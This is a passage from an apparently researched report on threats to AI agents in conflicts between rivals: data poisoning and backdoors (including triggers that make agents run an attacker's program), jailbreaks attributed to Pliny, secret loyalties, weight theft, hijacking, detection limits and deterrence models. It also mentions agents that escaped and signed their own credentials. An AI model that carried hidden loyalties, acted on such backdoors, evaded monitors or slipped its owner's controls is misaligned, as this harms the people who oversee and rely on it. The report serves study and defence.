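| Public training data | The ability to publish text online | Poisoned documents among billions of others |
| Private training data | An insider or a break-in | Poisoned examples in a smaller dataset, and perhaps access records |
| Direct changes to the weights | Permission to alter the weights file | A file that differs from saved versions, and often a sudden drop in performance |
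| Replacement of the whole file | Access to the machines that run the model | A file that doesn't match the one the developer trained |

Poisoning public data is open to the widest range of attackers but gives them the least control. Banerjee compares it to "spray and pray", since the developer may never collect the poisoned text, may filter it out, or may undo its effect in post-training. It is also slow, because developers train new models only occasionally. A rival that wanted a backdoor in place for a particular conflict would have to publish the text months earlier, without knowing whether the attack would work.

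Private data gives an attacker more control than public data does. An insider can study the developer's filters and prepare examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check private data less carefully because they expect attacks from outside. Even reading every example may not reveal the tampering, since in subliminal learning a model picks up traits from text that appears unrelated to them.

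Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct changes to the weights. Setting many of them to zero leaves obvious gaps, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text, which the developer can see by comparing it with versions saved during training. A more careful change to a few weights might hardly affect performance, but an exact comparison with a trusted copy of the file would still reveal it. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to run such checks.

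An attacker can avoid all the defences that protect training data by replacing the whole model file. It trains a poisoned version on its own machines and puts it where the owner's servers will load it. If the attacker has already stolen the weights, it can start from the owner's real model and change only what it needs to, so the replacement would behave almost exactly as the owner expects. But replacing the file is the easiest change to detect if the owner regularly checks that the servers are loading the model it trained.

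Some tampering doesn't touch the model. Banerjee and Aarne mention attackers who introduce bugs into the software that trains models, to slow a rival's progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions attacks that corrupt a database an AI system relies on. In either case, someone inspecting the weights might find nothing wrong.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger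 phrase appeared.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. It also held when they further trained a finished model to comply with harmful requests, a more dangerous behaviour. Increasing the clean data in that experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

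But gibberish is easy to teach, and although a rival could use it to disable an agent, it wouldn't make the agent work for the rival. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. A backdoor that made a model switch languages gradually weakened when they continued pretraining on clean data.

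Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled much of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, taught the models to download and run a program of the attacker's choice when they saw a trigger. In a real attack, tampering with the training data in this way would let the attacker hijack the agent.

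The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the company's own systems without the attacker's help. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command.

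| Model size | Success with a company name in a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. In ordinary tests without the trigger, the agents never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability. The company-name trigger also worked on file paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern. The target supplies this trigger itself, so the attacker largely avoids the problem of delivering it to the copies.

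However, the attack needed about 500,000 documents to produce the results in the table, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, one 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when trained on the full set. Those 2,500 documents contained roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, so teaching an agent to take a specific action appears to be much harder than teaching a model to produce gibberish.

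It is also unclear how this applies to much larger models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose steadily with model size. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so they can't tell whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. Half a million documents might be enough for a frontier model if the number matters, but an attacker might need a hundred times as many if the share does. The behaviour was also a fixed command, so they didn't show that poisoned public data can teach an agent to adapt its sabotage to each situation.

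Both experiments put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at public discussion pages across the web, while earlier work had concentrated on well-known sources such as Wikipedia. They estimated how much planted text would survive crawling and filtering, and concluded that poisoning through these pages is feasible.

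### Did anyone poison DeepSeek R1 or Grok 4?

Banerjee and Aarne present the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a real case of deliberate poisoning. They write that Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher known for getting AI models to ignore their restrictions, backdoored it in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work, even without internet access. It concludes that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreak prompts, which covered more than 25 models. But it quotes no confirmation from DeepSeek and doesn't compare the results with those from similar prompts that left out Pliny's name. It also calls the incident data poisoning without showing that Pliny published the collection in order to poison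 R1. DeepSeek may have collected the prompts with its other training data.

A similar incident with another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, was deliberate but probably wasn't poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny planted text on the internet and, months later, got the model to find it with its search tool. A researcher at Cato Networks, a security company, classed this as indirect prompt injection. By this report's definitions, it is a brief hijacking, because the text affected the model while it was answering and didn't change its weights.

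Banerjee describes the case of Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as an accident. Pliny had posted so many of these prompts on X, the social network whose posts xAI used for training, that mentioning Pliny's name was reportedly enough to remove Grok's restrictions. Banerjee found no evidence that Pliny intended this. The account is second-hand. Grok 4 could also search the internet, so a careful tester would have to rule out search before attributing the effect to the training data.

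Grok 4 also comes up in discussions of secret loyalties because users noticed in July 2025 that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that when someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed Grok's instructions. If this explanation is right, the behaviour wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose. But it does show that a widely used model can favour one person's views without its developer planning it.

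None of these cases is good evidence that a hostile attacker has poisoned a leading model. The R1 and Grok cases suggest that public text can affect a released model in ways its developer didn't intend. An outsider has less control over this than over any other part of the attack.

### Can the owner find a backdoor?

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. An owner faces this problem when it gets a model from someone else and can't inspect the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

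Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the owner has similar models to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

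Reese and colleagues say neither method is adequate for today's large language models, and they call the situation a "security crisis". One reason is that there are too many possible triggers to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing a million of them every second would take about 32 years. Trigger inversion doesn't have to try each one, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or something about the course of a conversation, with no fixed words to find.

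A detector can also raise an alarm about a model that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these like planted backdoors. An owner that finds one should fix it, but can't conclude that a rival put it there. A rival that has stolen the weights may not need to plant a backdoor if it can find a natural trojan that works as well.

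False alarms are a serious problem if tampering is rare. Suppose one model in 100 contains a planted backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of sound models. Only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so an owner that threw out every flagged model would mostly be throwing out sound ones.

An owner who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that existing methods can reduce the threat but can't assure the owner that the model is clean. *Be Kind, Rewrite* reports that no effective method is known for removing backdoors learned in fine-tuning, and recommends rewriting suspicious data before training on it. The safest remedy is probably to go back to an earlier version of the model, if the owner can tell which versions are clean.

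Banerjee points out that an owner that trained the model itself and has a reliable record of the training data can also run all of that data through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, since the trigger should appear somewhere in it. This would be expensive, and it could fail if the model learned its trigger indirectly from examples that don't contain it.

The owner can also watch what its agents do. Hu and colleagues recommend this because a backdoored agent eventually has to act, whatever its trigger. A monitor that blocks unapproved downloads would have stopped the attack in their experiment without checking file paths. Monitoring works less well if the harmful action looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle mistake in software, or if the attacker has tampered with the monitor too.

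### Are secret loyalties a realistic threat?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should treat these loyalties as a priority. Researchers have already built simple versions that audits of the models' behaviour failed to detect. Other experiments have separately shown that attackers can poison web data and that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. The paper warns that someone could combine these abilities as organisations hand more important work to AI.

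The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February, is more cautious. It says researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect hidden objectives to become more sophisticated and harder to detect as models become more capable. Others believe security measures will be enough to protect AI systems.

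These positions are closer than they sound. The case for taking the threat seriously rests partly on what attackers may soon be able to do, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* acknowledges that nobody knows whether current methods can produce broad loyalties, in which a model decides when and how to help its principal. The experiments by Hu and colleagues came out eight months after the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and make backdoors from public data look considerably more feasible. They provide much less evidence about broad loyalties, because their agents learned one fixed command.

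Whether security will be enough depends on who the attacker is and how it gets in. Good security could stop an outsider from reaching private data or replacing the weights, but it can't stop anyone from publishing poisoned text on the web. It may also fail against senior executives, who, Banerjee and Aarne warn, can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A rival that recruited an executive could get past defences that would keep out its hackers.

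Defenders can test for a secret loyalty by checking whether an agent favours a likely principal, since only a limited number of governments, companies and people have the means and motive to be its principal. An evaluator could give the agent two contracts to review, identical except that one comes from a suspected principal and the other from an unrelated company, and compare the reviews. Enough of these pairs might reveal even a small preference. But a capable model may recognise the test and behave well, and a narrow loyalty might not appear in any of the situations the evaluator tries.

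Banerjee is most concerned about a world in which attackers can reliably train a loyalty into a model but nobody can prove it is there. These two conditions are in tension, because the attacker also needs to know whether its work succeeded. It can test the poisoned model before planting it, but may be unable to check it again once the owner trains it further. The attacker could then start a conflict relying on a loyalty that the owner had unknowingly trained away.

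## How does each affect the risk of war between rivals?

An attacker that has improved its chances of winning still has a reason not to fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why rational rivals sometimes fail to do this. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

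In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and expects information failures and commitment problems to be unusually severe. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, neither side has earlier wars to learn from, and an AI system's abilities may jump suddenly. Much of this would also apply to two rivals whose forces are AI agents.

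Suppose two rivals dispute a stake worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the attacker has a chance p of winning, war is worth p − 0.1 to the attacker and 1 − p − 0.1 to the owner. So the attacker will accept any share above p − 0.1, and the owner will concede any share up to p + 0.1. At even odds, both sides prefer peace if the attacker gets between 0.4 and 0.6. As long as they agree on p, there is always a range of possible deals, as wide as their combined losses from fighting. The worked examples below are this report's own.

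### An observed hijacking

Suppose an attacker hijacks some of the owner's copies, and both sides can see that this has raised the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The attacker now wants at least 0.6 of the stake, and the owner will concede up to 0.8. They can no longer keep an even split, but they could agree to give the attacker 0.7, and the owner would then lose a fifth of the stake without a fight.

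This peaceful outcome depends on the attacker's advantage lasting. If the owner can recall its copies next week, the attacker's chance of winning will fall back to 0.5, and it can then expect about half the stake, while fighting today is worth 0.6 of the stake. A hijacker that expects to lose its captured units has a reason to use them quickly. The owner can still prevent an attack, but only by giving the attacker something it can't take back later. The attacker would have little reason to trust a promise to share the stake, because the owner could break it once it had its copies back.

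A settlement is also harder to reach when the rivals are disputing control of forces. Goldstein gives the example of high ground such as the Golan Heights, which makes whoever holds it stronger in the next dispute. Similarly, if an owner gives a hijacker compute to avoid a fight, the hijacker can run more copies and demand more later.

### Hidden tampering

Now suppose the attacker has secretly tampered with the owner's copies, raising the attacker's chance of winning to 0.75. The attacker expects 0.65 from war, so it won't accept less. The owner still believes the odds are even, so it will concede at most 0.6. No deal satisfies both, so they fight.

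On average, the war leaves the attacker with 0.65 and the owner with 0.15. If the owner had known about the tampering, the two could have agreed on 0.75 for the attacker and 0.25 for the owner, and each would have been 0.1 better off.

They fight because their estimates differ by 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 they would lose between them by fighting. A smaller advantage might not cause a war. If the tampering had raised the attacker's chance of winning only to 0.65, the attacker would have accepted 0.55, and the owner would have been willing to concede that much.

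In this model, tampering that has failed is just as likely to cause a war as tampering that works, as long as the attacker doesn't know it failed. Suppose the attacker planted a secret loyalty that the owner has unknowingly trained away. The odds are really even, but the attacker still believes it has a 0.75 chance of winning, so it turns down an offer of 0.6 and gets an average of 0.4 from the war.

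If a rival refuses an offer of 0.6, the owner might suspect that something is wrong with its own forces. But a rival with no secret advantage could also refuse, hoping for a better offer. If the owner raised its offer after every refusal, it would reward bluffing.

### A discovered theft

Theft can lead to war even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose the owner discovers that a weak rival has copied its weights but hasn't yet got them running. The rival's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.6 once the copies are working.

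Fighting now is worth 0.6 of the stake to the owner. If the owner waits, the thief will be able to demand between 0.5 and 0.7, leaving the owner between 0.3 and 0.5, so the owner prefers to fight now. The thief would like to prevent this by promising never to demand more than its present strength justifies, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once its copies are running.

Political scientists call this a preventive war. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which it carried out before Iraq could build a weapon.

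A thief may be able to persuade the owner to wait. Suppose the stake's value arrives gradually, like income from a market, and the thief lets the owner have all of it until the copies are ready. If the owner then expects 0.4 of whatever remains, waiting is worth as much as fighting only if at least a third of the stake's total value arrives before the balance shifts. A country building a bomb over several years might be able to offer that much. A thief that needs only a few days to start its copies can give up almost nothing in that time. Research that Goldstein cites also finds fast shifts more dangerous, partly because they leave the declining side less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate.

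The owner might hold back for at least two reasons. Fighting helps only if it stops the thief from using the weights, which may be impossible if the thief has hidden several copies. And an owner that expects to have a much better model within months may decide that the stolen one isn't worth a war.

### What is left after the attacker reveals the attack?

An attacker could avoid the war over hidden tampering by telling the owner about it. If the owner believed the attacker and could not reverse the tampering, the two sides would settle. But telling the owner may also help the owner undo the attack.

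| Attack | What the owner can do once it knows | Attacker's chance of winning if the owner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, copies running | Close the way in, but not take back the copy | Still 0.6 |
| Hijacking | Cancel credentials and restart the copies | Falls from 0.7 to 0.5 |
| Tampering | Repair or replace the model | Falls from 0.75 to 0.5 |

Suppose a thief has its copies running and the owner doesn't know. The thief's real chance of winning is 0.6 but the owner believes it is 0.3, so the thief wants at least 0.5 and the owner offers at most 0.4. The thief can prevent this war by proving that it has the weights and enough compute to use them. To prove it has the weights, it can, for example, give the numbers from parts of the file that the owner chooses. The owner can't take the copy back, so the two sides can settle. But if the thief reveals the theft before its copies are running,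 it invites a preventive war.

Tampering is much harder to reveal safely. If the attacker tells the owner and the owner repairs the model, the odds are even again and the attacker can expect about 0.5, less than the 0.65 it expected from war. If the owner might not repair the model in time, and the two sides then settle according to their real odds, the attacker gains by revealing the tampering only if the chance of repair is below 40%.

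Backdoors might meet that condition, since owners can't reliably find or remove them. An attacker could also reveal one trigger and keep others secret. The attacker may not even need a real backdoor. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could put backdoors into American models, or merely claim to have done so, and either might stop the United States from trusting those models with sensitive work.

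A hijacker can also announce what it has done and still keep the hijacked copies, if it controls the means of recalling them. One that can sign its own credentials, as OpenAI's escaped agents could in July 2026, can keep the copies until the owner replaces the whole system.

An owner that learns of a theft can sometimes remove much of the thief's advantage. If the stolen copy was useful mainly for finding flaws in the owner's agents, the owner can retrain or replace those agents.

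### Secret weapons and nuclear deterrence

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes the same problem with cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. A country can show off its nuclear missiles because a rival that knows about them still can't stop them all. If it shows off a cyberattack, the rival can usually fix the flaw it exploits. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think cyberattacks are better for winning wars than for preventing them.

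Their historical comparison is Pearl Harbor. Japan couldn't use its planned attack as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet and the attack would no longer have worked.

They also describe an American programme called Canopy Wing, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. By the definitions used here, sending false orders would have been hijacking through the command channel. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone seriously planned to do this without also destroying the Soviet nuclear forces, because the effect would have been temporary and the Soviet Union would have rushed to restore its ability to launch.

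Disabling a rival's ability to retaliate makes a first strike much more tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the rival is worthwhile only for a prize above 910. With a 90% chance, the prize only has to be above about 12. An attacker that believes it has disabled most of an owner's copies might therefore start a war over something quite small.

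Gartzke and Lindsay describe what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether an attacker has really compromised the target's command system and whether the target detects and fixes the problem.

| | Command system is sound | Command system is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence | War |
| Target detects a problem it can't fix | Attacker can bluff | Attacker can coerce the target |
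| Target detects and fixes a problem | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Hidden tampering with an AI agent belongs in the top right. In the middle row, an attacker might win concessions without a war, but a target that thinks it is losing its forces may use them while it can. In the bottom row, the target has regained its full strength, or never lost it, but now believes that its rival was preparing to attack.

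Gartzke and Lindsay argue that hidden tampering can raise the risk of war between nuclear-armed rivals, although the bargaining model seems to suggest that such rivals have less to fear from it, because war would do them so much more damage. If the damage to each side were 0.5 instead of 0.1, no difference in their estimates could rule out a deal. But Gartzke and Lindsay's argument doesn't require either side to choose nuclear war. In a nuclear crisis, each side may take steps that increase the risk of war, hoping the other will back down. An attacker that has disabled its rival's forces sees no need to back down, and the rival doesn't know that it should. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong country and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong one is more likely to succeed at tampering and the weak one is less likely to notice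 it.

### A wargame with 115 teams

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people behave when they have such a secret advantage, or fear that their rival has one. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people in 115 teams, mostly of four to six, played the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. The players included military officers, officials, academics, business people and students. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades the players' country and considers using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario it played.

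The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyberattack that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, so that both seemed equally uncertain.

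No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The table shows what happened in the second, with team numbers from *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

| What the team had | Teams | Attacked the neighbour's nuclear command system | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| No exploit | 47 | Just over 30% | 0% |

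The percentages imply that about eight teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.4%. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it is a difference of only about two teams.

The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use the exploit, 19 planned to combine it with attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. One sign of this overconfidence is that nearly a third of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. An attacker that relies on a backdoor which no longer works would be making a similar mistake.

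Teams that knew they were vulnerable generally became more careful. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". These responses support Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a target might compromise when it learns that its forces are weaker than it thought.

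However, some teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate after any successful attack on the command system, even if the neighbour hadn't used nuclear weapons. An owner of AI agents might similarly allow each copy to retaliate without orders. A hijacker that seized the command channel could then no longer prevent retaliation, but a false alarm could start a war.

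The game is a limited test of what would happen after hidden tampering. Teams with a vulnerability knew about it, but an owner whose agents had been secretly corrupted would not. Teams that thought their systems were sound are a closer match, and none of them used nuclear weapons unless they also had an exploit. But nobody played the neighbour, so a confident attacker never faced an unsuspecting target. The exploit was also much more powerful than most real ones are likely to be, and the players were people, who may take different risks from AI agents.

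Schneider (2026) has since argued that the danger depends on how a country builds its command network. Highly centralised command nodes are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single channel that controls 100 AI copies is centralised in the same way, and an attacker may be confident that taking over the channel would disable every copy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

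Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to make a country so powerful that its rivals would fear for their survival, and the rivals would be in equal danger if the country lost control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

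In the bargaining model, MAIM is a response to a coming shift in power. A country that can stop the shift with a cyberattack doesn't need to start a war to prevent it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
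| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

The ladder includes theft and tampering, but not hijacking. That may be because its main purpose is to stop a rival from training a new model, not to fight agents already running.

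To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to make clear what it would sabotage and how far it would go. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects against attack.

Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it can't deter anyone until the victim suspects it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable anyway, which gives saboteurs cover. The same cover can prevent deterrence, because a government may blame a failed run on bad luck instead of seeing it as a warning.

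Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly calls for an attack. Countries may be unable to see what their rivals are building. Sabotage may also fail, because the victim can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. The saboteur also has to fear retaliation, and they note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

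Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that much of this criticism treats MAIM as a threat of retaliation, when its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They do propose a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that an imprecise line can still deter, pointing out that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

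Distinguishing between stopping a project and retaliating addresses some of the objections well, but not doubts about whether sabotage would work or fears about how the victim would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would risk escalation, and that clear stages and inspections would reduce that risk.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a government threatened with sabotage may as well carry on, because the worst sabotage can do is take away the project, which the government would also lose by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that refusing would leave the government worse off than giving in, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and face increasingly severe attacks. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the threat of losing the project may not be enough without a threat of something worse.

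*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals will be left with only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Delaney later split the case for MAIM into three claims, assuming that the United States leads in AI. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers about 70% likely. The second is that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, which is about 60% likely if the first claim is true. The third is that the United States then backs down, which is about 60% likely if the first two are true. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show how an argument can be unlikely to hold overall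 even when each step is more likely than not.

### Could the rival steal the model instead?

Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that China might not need to sabotage an American superintelligence, because it could steal the weights. If theft let it keep up, the United States would never get far enough ahead to dominate it. But Delaney cautions that China may have too little compute to compete even with the same model.

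An unnamed commenter defending MAIM replied under Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* supports this reading. But sabotage temporarily reduces the number of advanced projects, while theft gives a second country the same advanced model. If the main danger is that someone loses control of superintelligence, theft may increase that danger.

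Theft might still make war less likely. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 once its new model is ready. Fighting now is worth 0.4 of the stake to the rival, and waiting will leave it with at most 0.2, so it has a strong reason to attack. If the rival expects to steal the finished model and has the compute to run it, it can expect the odds to stay close to even and a later settlement to give it between 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no reason to fight now. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's development or stealing its best models.

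A rival with little compute gets less reassurance. If the stolen model only lowers the leader's chance from 0.9 to 0.8, the rival can expect between 0.1 and 0.3 from waiting and still prefers to fight.

Even a successful theft may not prevent war, because it gives the leader a reason to attack before the rival catches up. Suppose the leader's chance of winning has reached 0.9 and it discovers the theft before the rival's copies are running. War now is worth 0.8 to the leader, but if it waits until the odds are even again, it can expect only 0.4 to 0.6.

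## How does one compromise lead to another, and which defences stop which?

An attacker that succeeds with one kind of attack may gain what it needs for another. A hijacked agent can reach files that an outsider can't, and stolen weights might help an attacker corrupt the owner's next model. The evidence for these links ranges from working experiments to guesses.

### From a hijacked agent to stolen weights

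AI companies give their own agents access to internal code, data and machines, so an attacker that hijacks one starts inside the company's defences. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by the AI security company Irregular, calls such agents pivot points from which an attacker can reach internal resources.

Parts of this have already happened. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved from their entry points to other internal systems. But there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights through a hijacked agent.

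An attacker who gets in by hijacking an agent still has to move the weights out. A limit on outgoing data slows this theft as much as any other, unless the agent's job includes copying models to other sites, because then the theft might look like normal work.

Tampering could be an easier next step than theft, because the attacker only has to bring data in. The half-million poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment probably total a few hundred megabytes, while the model in the earlier theft calculation is 3.6 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne note that many AI companies want their models to automate AI research, which would give a misaligned model plenty of chances to interfere with its successor's training. A hijacked model would have the same chances.

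### From a backdoor to control

A backdoor can turn tampering into hijacking. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a trigger made agents download and run the attacker's program. This is good evidence for small models, but nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model.

A fixed command limits the attacker, who has to choose it months in advance. Banerjee describes a more flexible backdoor, a password that makes the model drop its restrictions for anyone who uses it. The attacker could then decide what to ask for once the conflict starts.

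Such a password is like a stolen credential that the owner can't cancel without retraining or replacing the model. But the attacker can't control what others do with the password if they learn it. The owner could check which of its models respond to it, and a third party could use the models too.

In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), data that looked harmless gave models a behaviour that appeared only with a password. But the behaviour was just favouring a chosen subject, which is much simpler than carrying out an attacker's orders.

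### What if the thief copies a marked or corrupted model?

An owner can hide a forensic watermark in a model's weights to recognise a stolen copy later. In the version that Brown and colleagues tested, the owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, which together encode a 128-bit message recording when and where the owner made that copy. If the file turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the message to find out which site it came from.

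The watermark took about a tenth of a second to compute. After training the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, Brown and colleagues could still read the whole message. But they didn't test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. It's also unclear whether the mark would survive the heavy compression that a thief might use to get the file out.

The owner also needs the stolen weights to read a watermark in them, and a rival that runs the model on its own machines won't hand them over. Such watermarks are therefore most useful when a thief sells or publishes the file, or when the owner recovers it. To check for a secret phrase that changes the model's answers, the owner only needs to query the stolen model, but the thief may never allow that either.

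A thief also copies any corruption in the weights. If a third party has put a backdoor in the owner's model, that party can use the same backdoor against the thief. Someone who downloads a leaked model instead of stealing it also risks getting a copy that an attacker has poisoned. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes how an attacker can poison a model's weights and redistribute them under the original name on a website that looks genuine.

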